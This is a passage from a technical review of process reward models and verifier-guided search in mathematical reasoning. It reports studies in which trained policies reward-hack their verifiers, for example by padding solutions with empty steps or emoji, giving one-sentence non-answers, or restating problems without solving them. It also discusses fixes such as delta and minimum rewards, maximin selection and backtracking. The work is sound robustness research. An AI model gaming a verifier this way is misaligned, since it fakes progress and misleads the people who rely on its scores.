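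In a control experiment, padding with no deceptive content worked just as well. On harder problems from MATH-500, the lowest-score rule still allowed 19 successful edits, but none raised the score by more than 0.020, compared with 0.232 for averaging. A second PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of successful edits, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. The number of successful edits is therefore a poor measure of exploitability unless it is reported with how much they raised the score.

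Averaging progress scores changes the incentive to pad a solution but doesn't remove it. If a problem starts with a 30% chance of success, the exact progress scores in a wrong solution add up to −0.30. That averages −0.06 over five steps and −0.03 over ten, so padding makes a wrong solution look better. With exact scores, a padded wrong solution still can't overtake a correct one, whose scores add up to +0.70. PAV search mostly avoids the issue by ranking prefixes on their latest step.

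Shihab and Afrin then ask what such an archive proves once developers have repaired the failures in it. If a valid upper bound shows that a share ρ of the cells is safe to within ε, at most 1 − ρ of the cells can still be worse than ε. That limits how common serious failures are and their average severity, but not the severity of the worst one, which may be in a cell that the search missed.

One demonstration used an artificial landscape of 576 cells with known severities, the highest of which was 1. After 96% of the cells were repaired, the worst remaining failure still had a severity of 0.62. At 99.8%, with one cell left, it was 0.15.

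A worst-case guarantee requires a limit on how far an unseen attack can be from a tested one. If no tested attack has severity above ε, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every possible attack lies within r of a tested one, then the worst failure has severity at most ε + L·r. For the partial audits the researchers considered on the real archive, the measured values give a bound of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. This is larger than the worst failure found before any repair, so the bound is not useful. It falls to 0.02 only when all 25 cells are audited, and even then the researchers call it a diagnostic, not a certificate, because 25 cells are far from covering everything a model could write.

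A search that finds no failures also does not show that a cell is safe in the theorem's sense, because that requires a proven upper bound on the cell's failures and a search gives only a lower bound.

On held-out problems, fine-tuning Qwen's PRM on the discovered failures reduced the share with a successful edit from 15% to between 4% and 7%, and the largest gain in score from 0.333 to about 0.2. Random collections of attacks worked as well as the archive for fine-tuning, so the archive is more useful for organising an audit than for supplying better training data.

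### Policies that learn to please the verifier

Reinforcement learning is a much longer search. The policy generates solutions, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring text more likely. The next round starts from a policy that is already more likely to produce text the verifier scores highly.

In their third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM score as its only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake for a correctness PRM to penalize.

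The same PRM had resisted the optimised text, so passing one stress test is weak evidence that a PRM will pass another. A scorer that accurately predicted success should give the sentence a low score as a finished answer, and an exact measure of progress would give it no credit as a first step. The Skywork result is less reassuring, since that PRM was trained to predict success and the policy still inflated its score.

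The researchers rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to see what the policy had learned. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original policy scored 0.246. They attribute 43% of the gain over the original policy to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because the policy could solve so few of the problems. The problems were also too hard for the model before training, so accuracy had little room to fall.

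Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained policies on easier problems, where a loss would show. They used the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores as the reward and compared it with training on final answers alone:

| Policy and test | Trained on final answers | Trained on PRM scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.1 | 31.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 39.8 | 14.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3 | 92.0 |
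| 7B, MATH500 | 61.7 | 61.0 |

The smaller policy lost more than half its accuracy, while the larger 7B policy lost almost none. This suggests that collapse is not inevitable, though it is unclear whether the 7B policy was harder to corrupt or changed less during training.

Agrawal and colleagues also re-scored solutions to a set of hard problems with a Math-Shepherd PRM that was not used in training. Solutions from the policy trained on PRM scores averaged 0.508 with the Qwen PRM and 0.033 with Math-Shepherd. Solutions from their own method, which uses the PRM only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, averaged 0.201 with the Qwen PRM and 0.142 with Math-Shepherd. A second verifier can evidently expose inflated scores from the first, but it is not a substitute for checking answers, since both policies were right less than 2% of the time on these problems.

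In another case, accuracy collapsed only late in training. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained a 7B policy with a language model as judge. The judge could see a reference solution and marked the reasoning in each whole solution 0, 0.5 or 1, so it was not a step-level PRM. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% in the first 300 updates, close to the 46.3% peak for training on final answers. Then the solutions grew longer and accuracy declined. Between updates 600 and 700, it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% while the reward rose to its maximum. An evaluation that stopped at update 300 would have missed this collapse, just as a test at one beam width can miss what happens at the next.

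### Rewards that grow with every step

Some of these failures come from how training adds up step scores, not from the scores themselves. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels and added its step scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. Accuracy was lower than with the correct-answer reward alone.

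The policy had learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced generic lines such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, followed by a long run of steps as short as one word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12, but any positive score added to the total. The total reached 146, far more than the reward for a correct answer.

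Their delta rule removes this incentive by subtracting adjacent scores. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the PRM's scores, step k earns s_k − s_{k+1}, and the last step's own score drops out because the answer check already covers it. Training credits a step with its own reward and everything that follows. The later scores cancel, so the credit for step k is

α · s_k + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

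where α is the weight on the PRM. A hundred extra steps at the end then add nothing to the credit for earlier ones.

The delta rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one, while progress, s_k − s_{k−1}, subtracts the previous step's score. If the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the middle step makes progress of +0.2 but earns an immediate delta reward of −0.1. Its total credit is still positive because later rewards offset the −0.1. The delta rule therefore limits how much reward a policy can collect from a PRM, but it doesn't reward improvement itself. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that it stabilised training for several 1.5B and 7B models, as did a simpler rule that gives zero to any step scoring above a threshold and a penalty to any step below it.

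In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. They trained a 7B correctness PRM on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it to train three Qwen models. Their method, PURE, assigns the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. A solution's value therefore stays within the range of a single score, however many steps it has.

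In one of their training examples, the model writes three steps of planning, which the PRM scores highly, and six steps of working, some of them wrong. Summing the scores makes the planning steps more likely and the faulty working less likely, so the model shifts towards planning without solving the problem. Using the minimum score instead makes every step in the failed solution less likely, with the largest reduction for the first wrong step.

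Summing the step rewards made training collapse almost at once. Using the minimum step reward instead, PURE matched training on checked answers with about 30% as many updates. But Cheng and colleagues saw some policies shrink their solutions to a single step or none, similar to the one-sentence answer that the Qwen PRM wrongly scored highly. Mixing in checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the reward hacking further. The minimum stops a policy from gaining reward by adding steps, but a short solution with nothing to criticise can still score well.

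### Training with progress rewards

Setlur and colleagues report the most favourable training result for a progress score. They compared 2B and 9B Gemma policies trained with the effective reward against policies trained only on outcomes. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher at both sizes, and the PAV runs needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. (The abstract gives more than 6 points and a factor of 5 to 6.) For up to 128 attempts, the 2B policy's coverage was over 7 points higher when trained with a PAV than when trained on outcomes.

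These runs lasted 10,000 updates for the 2B model and 5,000 for the 9B model, with a fixed verifier. The policies soon became stronger than the provers used to train the verifier, and the reward still helped. If the PAV had errors as easy to exploit as those in the other studies, accuracy should have suffered.

Several features of the training protected against score inflation, however. The reward still included success on the final answer, which Tiwari and colleagues left out. Solutions could be at most 512 tokens, which limited padding, and a small penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting point. Setlur and colleagues compared accuracies but did not compare the PAV's scores with true success as training went on, so milder inflation could have gone unnoticed.

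They also describe a failure with the same general set-up, in which they rewarded the policy with Q^π + αQ^μ, using the prover's Q-value in place of its progress. The policy learned to begin every answer by saying that it would rephrase the problem. According to the main text, policies trained with Q-values from strong provers only rephrased the questions and did not solve them. In the printed examples, however, each response rephrases the question, gives a few lines of working and reaches an answer, and at least one answer is right (the sum of five consecutive integers as 5n + 10).

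Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time, both before and after the policy restates it. The Q-value of restating is then 0.95. If α is 3, as in the 9B runs with progress rewards, a bonus based on Q-values gives restating 2.85, while a useful step that raises the prover's chance to 97% earns 2.91. If the bonus is based on progress instead, restating earns 3 × (0.95 − 0.95) = 0 because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success, and the useful step earns 3 × (0.97 − 0.95) = 0.06.

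The two rewards differ only by a constant at each prefix, so on average they give the same update. Setlur and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of rewarding progress to less noisy updates. In a finite sample, a large bonus for whatever the model happened to write can reinforce a common but useless opening before the policy discovers anything better. Their PAV runs also subtracted a learned baseline, which should remove most of that constant. If the failed runs also subtracted one, noise may be only part of the explanation.

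On average, the delta rule credits a step with the policy's own chance of success plus α times the PRM's score. This has the same form as Q^π + αQ^μ, yet the delta rule stabilised training for Gao, Xu and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, verifiers and training algorithms, and the PRM used with the delta rule did not come from an especially strong prover. The rephrasing failure is therefore good evidence against rewarding Q-values from a prover that nearly always succeeds, but weaker evidence against Q-values in general.

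Centring scores in other ways can also help. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used a PRM that estimates the chance of success. It gave 0.736 to a fluent solution with a wrong answer. The average over all wrong attempts at the same problem was also high, at 0.643, so subtracting it left a bonus of only 0.093. This removes an error that many wrong solutions share, much as measuring progress removes an error that persists between steps. The correction requires knowing which answers are wrong, so a search on a new problem couldn't use it.

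None of these studies attacked a PAV directly. Agrawal and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Shihab and Afrin worked mainly with correctness PRMs. The PRMs used by Gao, Xu and colleagues and by Rezaei Ravari and colleagues were closer to value models, and Tiwari and colleagues attacked both kinds. The longest optimisation against a PAV in these experiments was the training its developers ran to improve accuracy rather than to break the PAV.

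### From training back to search

A verifier can fail as a training reward and still be useful for selecting solutions. Cheng and colleagues used their PRM to select among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem and reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. Training collapsed when the reward was the sum of the same PRM's scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues likewise found that reward models that worked well at test time could damage training.

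Part of the reason is that search tries relatively few steps. A beam search that keeps four prefixes and samples 12 continuations of each generates at most 480 candidate steps over ten rounds. If the policy writes some overrated step once in 1,000 attempts, the search has about a 38% chance of encountering it, but at once in a million the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. Training also has to sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it, but each update can make a slightly more extreme version likely. A search with a fixed model can't build on earlier problems in this way, because it starts afresh on each one.

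Training and search also create different incentives. Summing rewards encourages extra steps, whereas a beam ranked by the latest score has no running total to inflate. The collapse that Gao, Xu and colleagues observed is therefore mainly a warning for searches that add up raw scores. But the same types of bad solution appeared in beam search with the PaLM verifier, which ended in repetitive filler and in solutions of one or two steps without any training of the policy. Training experiments are probably better for identifying a verifier's errors than for predicting how wide a search must be to find them.

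Good training results should be read with the same caution. PAV training worked best with α at 5 for the 2B policy and 3 for the 9B policy, while search worked best at 0.5 for both, among values from 0 to 1. A reward that is mostly progress can teach a policy well because training averages over many samples and can recover from a bad update, but beam search can't recover a prefix it has deleted.

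## Changing the selection rule instead of the score

A wrong score harms a search only when the search acts on it, and ordinary beam search acts on every error large enough to change the ranking. Several groups have kept the verifier and changed the rule for choosing which prefixes survive. Their methods are alternatives to progress scores, but both can make a beam more varied, which may partly explain the gains from PAVs.

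### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan propose maximin search, which favors high scores but charges the beam for keeping prefixes that resemble one another. Out of all the candidates in a round, it looks for the set that maximises

s·q − B√(qᵀKq)

Here, s lists the PRM's scores, and q has a 1 for each prefix the search keeps and a 0 for each one it drops, so s·q is the total score of the kept prefixes. K contains the similarity between every pair of prefixes, from 0 to 1, calculated from the PRM's internal representation of the text. B is the assumed size of the verifier's errors (not the beam width). Setting B to zero gives ordinary beam search.

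Suppose four candidates score 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.50, and the beam has room for two. Candidates 1 and 2 are nearly the same solution, with a similarity of 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.60. With B = 0.5, the best four pairs are:

| Pair kept | Total score | √(qᵀKq) | Total score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.58 | 1.975 | 0.593 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.54 | 1.789 | 0.646 |
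| 2 and 3 | 1.52 | 1.789 | 0.626 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.30 | 1.789 | 0.406 |

Ordinary beam search keeps candidates 1 and 2. Maximin search replaces candidate 2 with candidate 3, which lowers the total score by 0.04, and would do so for any B above about 0.22. It doesn't keep candidate 4, which is no more distinctive than candidate 3 and scores much lower.

The penalty comes from an assumption that the verifier makes similar errors on similar text. If two prefixes are identical, it makes the same error on both, so their combined error can reach 2B. For two unrelated prefixes, the limit on the overall size of the errors caps the combined error at √2 × B, or about 1.41B. Joo and Klabjan prove that B√(qᵀKq) is exactly the largest total error possible for a given set. The search therefore maximises the lowest total true value that the set could have.

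The penalty mainly helps when a viable prefix narrowly misses the beam. Joo and Klabjan show that when ordinary search fills the beam with similar dead ends, the penalty favors replacing one of them with a viable prefix that scores only slightly lower. With 16 places, the similarities above and B = 0.1, the viable prefix can score up to about 0.03 below the lowest-scoring prefix that ordinary search keeps. A prefix that the PRM badly underrates is still dropped. If the beam has only one place, the penalty is B for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice, just as subtracting the parent's value doesn't affect a greedy search.

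True step values are unavailable in practice, so Joo and Klabjan set B from how much the PRM's scores vary within each trajectory. A progress bonus rewards a step for an upward jump in score, but large jumps in either direction make maximin search more cautious because they are taken as a sign that the verifier is less reliable.

### Gains from maximin search

Joo and Klabjan tested two small base policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5B Skywork PRM. Each search considered up to N candidates per round and kept a quarter of them:

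| Policy and benchmark | N | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

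Across 16 comparisons, including those on two sets of competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025), ordinary PRM beam search did worse than best-of-N in 9, while maximin search did worse in none. Both searches used the same policy and PRM, so the ordinary selection rule left useful information in the scores unused. The maximin rule added less than 1% to the running time.

The size of the gain is less certain. Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search, but the averages in their results table are about 28% at N = 16 and 3% at N = 64 for Qwen, and about 26% and 9% for Phi. The large averages depend on AIME, where each set has 30 problems. For instance, Qwen's rise from 8.9% to 16.7% on the 2024 set is a little over two extra problems per run. On MATH-500, the gains are between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

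The results also don't show that maximin search can be widened further. As N increased, its lead on MATH-500 grew for Phi but shrank for Qwen. The search also kept one candidate in four at both budgets, so selection never became stricter.

A second experiment added independent random noise to the PRM's scores, using the Qwen policy on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a noise standard deviation of 1.0, accuracy fell by 12.7% in relative terms for ordinary beam search but only 1.4% for maximin. At 3.0, it fell by 16.9% and 5.4%, respectively.

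The starting points for these falls are unclear. Joo and Klabjan first give noise-free accuracies of 76% for beam search and 79% for maximin, but later give 71% for beam search. The reported falls fit starting points of 71% and 74%. If those are correct, beam search solved nine fewer problems with noise of 1.0 and maximin solved one fewer, and with noise of 3.0 they solved 59 and 70 problems respectively. The policy solves 70.4% of the full benchmark in a single greedy attempt, so maximin with nearly useless scores did about as well as the policy alone, while beam search did considerably worse.

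This is encouraging, but independent noise affects near-identical prefixes differently, and the penalty wasn't designed for that kind of error. A test with errors shared by similar prefixes would be closer to the theory and to the likely failures of a learned verifier.

Joo and Klabjan argue that their penalty differs from ordinary diversity bonuses because it comes from a model of verifier error. They didn't compare it with any other way of diversifying a beam, so the error model may not matter much, and two of their results would fit a simple benefit from variety. A fixed penalty with B = 0.1 solved 78 of the 100 problems, compared with 79 for the adaptive version. Maximin's lead over a beam search that ranks text by likelihood was largest at the lowest sampling temperature (8.0 points, compared with 4.0 at the highest), where the policy's proposals are most repetitive.

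### Steps that the search can undo

Maximin search still deletes prefixes for good. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes an algorithm called VGB that can back out of a step. It treats all possible partial solutions as a tree and wanders around it at random. From the current prefix, it can add a step or remove the latest one, with these weights:

- Add a particular step: the base policy's probability of writing it, times the verifier's value for the prefix it would create.
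- Remove the latest step: the verifier's value for the current prefix.

VGB also stays put half the time, a technical device that helps the walk settle down.

Suppose the verifier values the current prefix at 0.30, and the policy is equally likely to write either of two next steps, with values of 0.50 and 0.10. The weights for adding them are 0.25 and 0.05, and the weight for going back is 0.30. Of VGB's moves, 50% therefore go back, 42% add the better step and 8% add the worse one. Now suppose the verifier overrated the prefix and values both next steps at only 0.02. The total weight for going forward falls to 0.02 while the weight for going back stays at 0.30, so 94% of VGB's moves go back.

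This rule uses the same comparison as a progress score. VGB is more likely to go back than forward exactly when the average estimated progress of the available steps is negative. But if the estimate is wrong, a beam search may permanently delete a sound prefix, whereas VGB can return to it.

VGB is also meant to sample correct solutions in the proportions in which the base policy generates them, rather than to find the highest score as beam search does. In the long run, it crosses each link in the tree equally often in both directions, so wrong values in the middle of the tree change how much time it spends there but not the relative frequency of finished solutions.

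The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that finished solutions get exact rewards. For solutions of H steps, a walk whose length grows roughly as H² then ends on a finished solution with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it does, its output distribution is as close as desired to the right one. Repeating the walk until it ends on a finished solution takes roughly H³ moves in total. Without backtracking, small errors can accumulate. In one constructed example, the verifier slightly overrates every prefix that ends in a particular letter, and the resulting distortion grows in proportion to ε√H until sampling fails.

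These assumptions are hard to meet in mathematical reasoning. Strictly, a factor-of-(1 + ε) bound requires every dead end to score exactly zero. A search on a new problem also has no answer key, so the verifier's errors on finished solutions remain. A second theorem doesn't require exact rewards and requires errors to be small only on average, but its guarantee is much weaker. With ten steps and ε = 0.5, it allows VGB to produce typical good solutions about 10,000 times less often than it should, even before counting the 10% of solutions that the bound may miss. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the verifier is only known to have a small average absolute error, which is roughly what ordinary training aims for.

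The researchers tested VGB on artificial sequence tasks, strings of balanced brackets, Python test cases and sentences without the letter "e", but not on mathematical reasoning. On the brackets, no setting of two standard block-by-block methods beat VGB in both accuracy and variety with a similar number of calls to the base model. On the Python task, VGB matched the intended mix of test-case lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests. The benefits mostly required extra computation. These runs also stopped at the first finished solution, which the theorem doesn't cover.

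### Exact values that mislead a beam

The earlier example of beam search failing with exact values comes from the same work. Solutions are strings of H binary digits, and the base policy writes each digit at random. A string that starts with 1 always earns a tiny reward of 2^(1 − H/2). A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if the second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise.

With H = 20, the average reward is about 0.002 after a first digit of 1 and about 0.001 after a 0, so beam search prefers the 1. The difference persists for the first ten digits, by which time 512 prefixes start with 1 and outrank every prefix that starts with 0. A beam that keeps 512 or fewer prefixes therefore loses the path to the full reward, even though every value is exact. An algorithm that samples solutions in proportion to their reward finds the full reward at least a third of the time.

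A progress bonus wouldn't help with the first choice, because the two digits share a parent. Scoring each prefix by the best reward reachable from it, instead of the average, would help. This problem can't arise when answers are either right or wrong, so in that case a better selection rule can only compensate for errors in the scores, including errors that a better verifier might have removed.

### Giving uncertain prefixes a chance

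In the follow-up to their study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues tried to make the search detect when its verifier is uncertain. The last layer of their value model produces ten versions of its estimate, each with a fixed random offset that the network is trained to cancel. It learns to do this for familiar text but not for unfamiliar text, so the spread of the estimates indicates the model's uncertainty.

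To fill each place in the beam, the search draws a new random blend of the ten variations, scores all the candidates with it and keeps the top one. If that candidate is already in the beam, the search draws again. Yu and colleagues call this group Thompson sampling. A prefix with a mediocre but uncertain score comes first in some draws, so it has a chance of surviving.

They tested this with Mistral 7B on GSM8K. With 16 finished solutions, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search and 90.8% for repeated sampling. With eight solutions, it was 87.5%, higher than for either of the other methods. With one solution, it was 67.8%, below the 75.4% for ordinary search, because a random draw sometimes misses the candidate that the verifier correctly scores highest.

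The comparison isolates the selection rule unusually well because Yu and colleagues obtained the ordinary value model by switching off the random part of the same trained network. In their test of stricter selection, described earlier, the new rule covered 5.5 percentage points more problems than ordinary search at the largest pool size, 256 candidates. This is more direct evidence of resistance to exploitation than any PAV experiment provides, because PAV searches always kept one candidate in three.

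Randomness seems to matter as much as knowing where the verifier is unsure. Adding each prefix's uncertainty to its score as a fixed bonus did worse than ordinary search. Yu and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size for every prefix, so their results don't show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

Yu and colleagues say that the method is ineffective on the harder MATH benchmark, where the value model is poor, and that a verifier can be confidently wrong. A later attempt at uncertainty-aware tree search, described earlier, also failed to improve on ordinary beam search.

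### Calibration and the size of the search

A verifier can rank prefixes well and still give inaccurate estimates of their chances of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with success rates from rollouts and found that the scores were often too high, especially on hard problems and with weak policies. On AIME problems, the average gap between the Qwen 7B PRM's score and the success rate was as high as 0.51. Retraining the PRM's output layer on rollouts reduced that gap to 0.07.

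PAV search depends on calibration in a way that ordinary beam search doesn't. As Park and colleagues point out, correcting every score by the same increasing curve can't change which prefixes an ordinary beam keeps. But it can change the ranking by effective reward, which depends partly on how much the score changes over a step. Suppose one prefix stays at 0.80 while another rises from 0.48 to 0.70. With the base policy as prover and α = 0.5, their effective rewards are 0.80 and 0.81, so the second ranks higher. If the verifier is overconfident and the true chances of success are the squares of its scores, the corrected effective rewards are 0.64 and 0.62, so the first ranks higher.

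Park and colleagues used calibrated scores to decide how widely to search. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 for p = 0.9 and 90 for p = 0.05. If the verifier overestimated p on the harder problem, the search would stop far too early.

Searching less sometimes gave better answers. A fixed beam search that kept eight prefixes and sampled eight continuations of each scored 70.2% on MATH-500 with a Llama 8B policy distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Using calibrated scores to choose the number of continuations raised accuracy to 85.4% with 40% of the computation. For the corresponding Qwen 7B policy, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4%. Accuracy changed much less for policies without this reasoning training. Sampling fewer continuations per prefix makes selection looser, so over-optimisation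 could explain the fixed search's weak results. But if the adaptive search also used the calibrated scores to rank prefixes, better ranking could have contributed.

### Did PAVs gain from progress or from variety?

A progress bonus often spreads the beam over more parents than ranking by Q-value does. PAV search could beat Q-value search, and cover more problems than repeated sampling, mainly because its beams are more varied.

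The example of prefixes X and Y can't distinguish between the two explanations. A rule that allowed only one continuation per parent would have kept X1 and Y1, the same two steps as the progress bonus, without measuring progress. Maximin search would have kept them too if B were above about 0.27, assuming a similarity of 0.95 between steps that share a parent and 0.60 between steps that don't.

The rules give different results when the less promising parent is getting worse. If Y's best step had lowered its chance of success from 0.30 to 0.25, the one-per-parent rule would still keep it. Under progress scoring, with the base policy as prover and α = 0.5, that step's effective reward would be 0.225, so X2, with 0.525, would be kept instead. Progress scores add variety selectively, but how much the selectivity contributes is an open question.

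Setlur and colleagues found that search with PAVs was eight times as efficient as search with the AlphaLLM heuristic, which is some evidence that PAVs contribute a lot. But the heuristic gives the same bonus to every continuation of a prefix, so it may not spread the beam over more parents.

A better experiment would use one Q-value network, one base policy and the same number of candidates throughout, and change only the selection rule:

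| Selection rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Q-value alone | Baseline |
| Q-value plus progress | The PAV rule |
| Q-value with a limit on continuations per parent | Variety without progress |
| Q-value with the maximin penalty | Variety based on similar text |
| Q-value plus progress, with parents' values shuffled | Same subtractions, but from the wrong parents |

The limit per parent and the maximin penalty should be tuned so that their beams contain about as many separate lines of reasoning as the PAV beam. If coverage is then equal, variety explains the gain. If the PAV rule still covers more problems, and shuffling the parents' values removes its lead, the information about progress must matter. The experiment should also test resistance to exploitation by making selection stricter, for example by raising the number of continuations per prefix from 3 to 12, and completing the discarded prefixes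 to see how many were viable.

### Combining progress with a robust rule

No published study appears to combine a learned progress verifier with maximin selection, backtracking or group Thompson sampling. The closest match is *PROMISE* (2026), a system that searches for formal proofs. It scores each proof state by how few goals remain, with a small penalty for length, and adds 0.25 for every goal that the latest step removed. An optional bonus favors proof methods that the search has used less often. Like the effective reward, this score adds a weighted progress bonus to a measure of promise, but it can also reward variety. *PROMISE* counts goals in proof states that it has already verified, so its progress term contains no learned estimate that a search could exploit.

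The combination could be useful because progress scores give all the continuations of an underrated prefix a shared false bonus, and maximin search addresses this weakness. In the earlier example, three such continuations scored 0.54 and a sound prefix scored 0.50, so the continuations would fill a beam with three places. With the same similarities as before, the maximin penalty would give one of those places to the sound prefix for any B above about 0.16.
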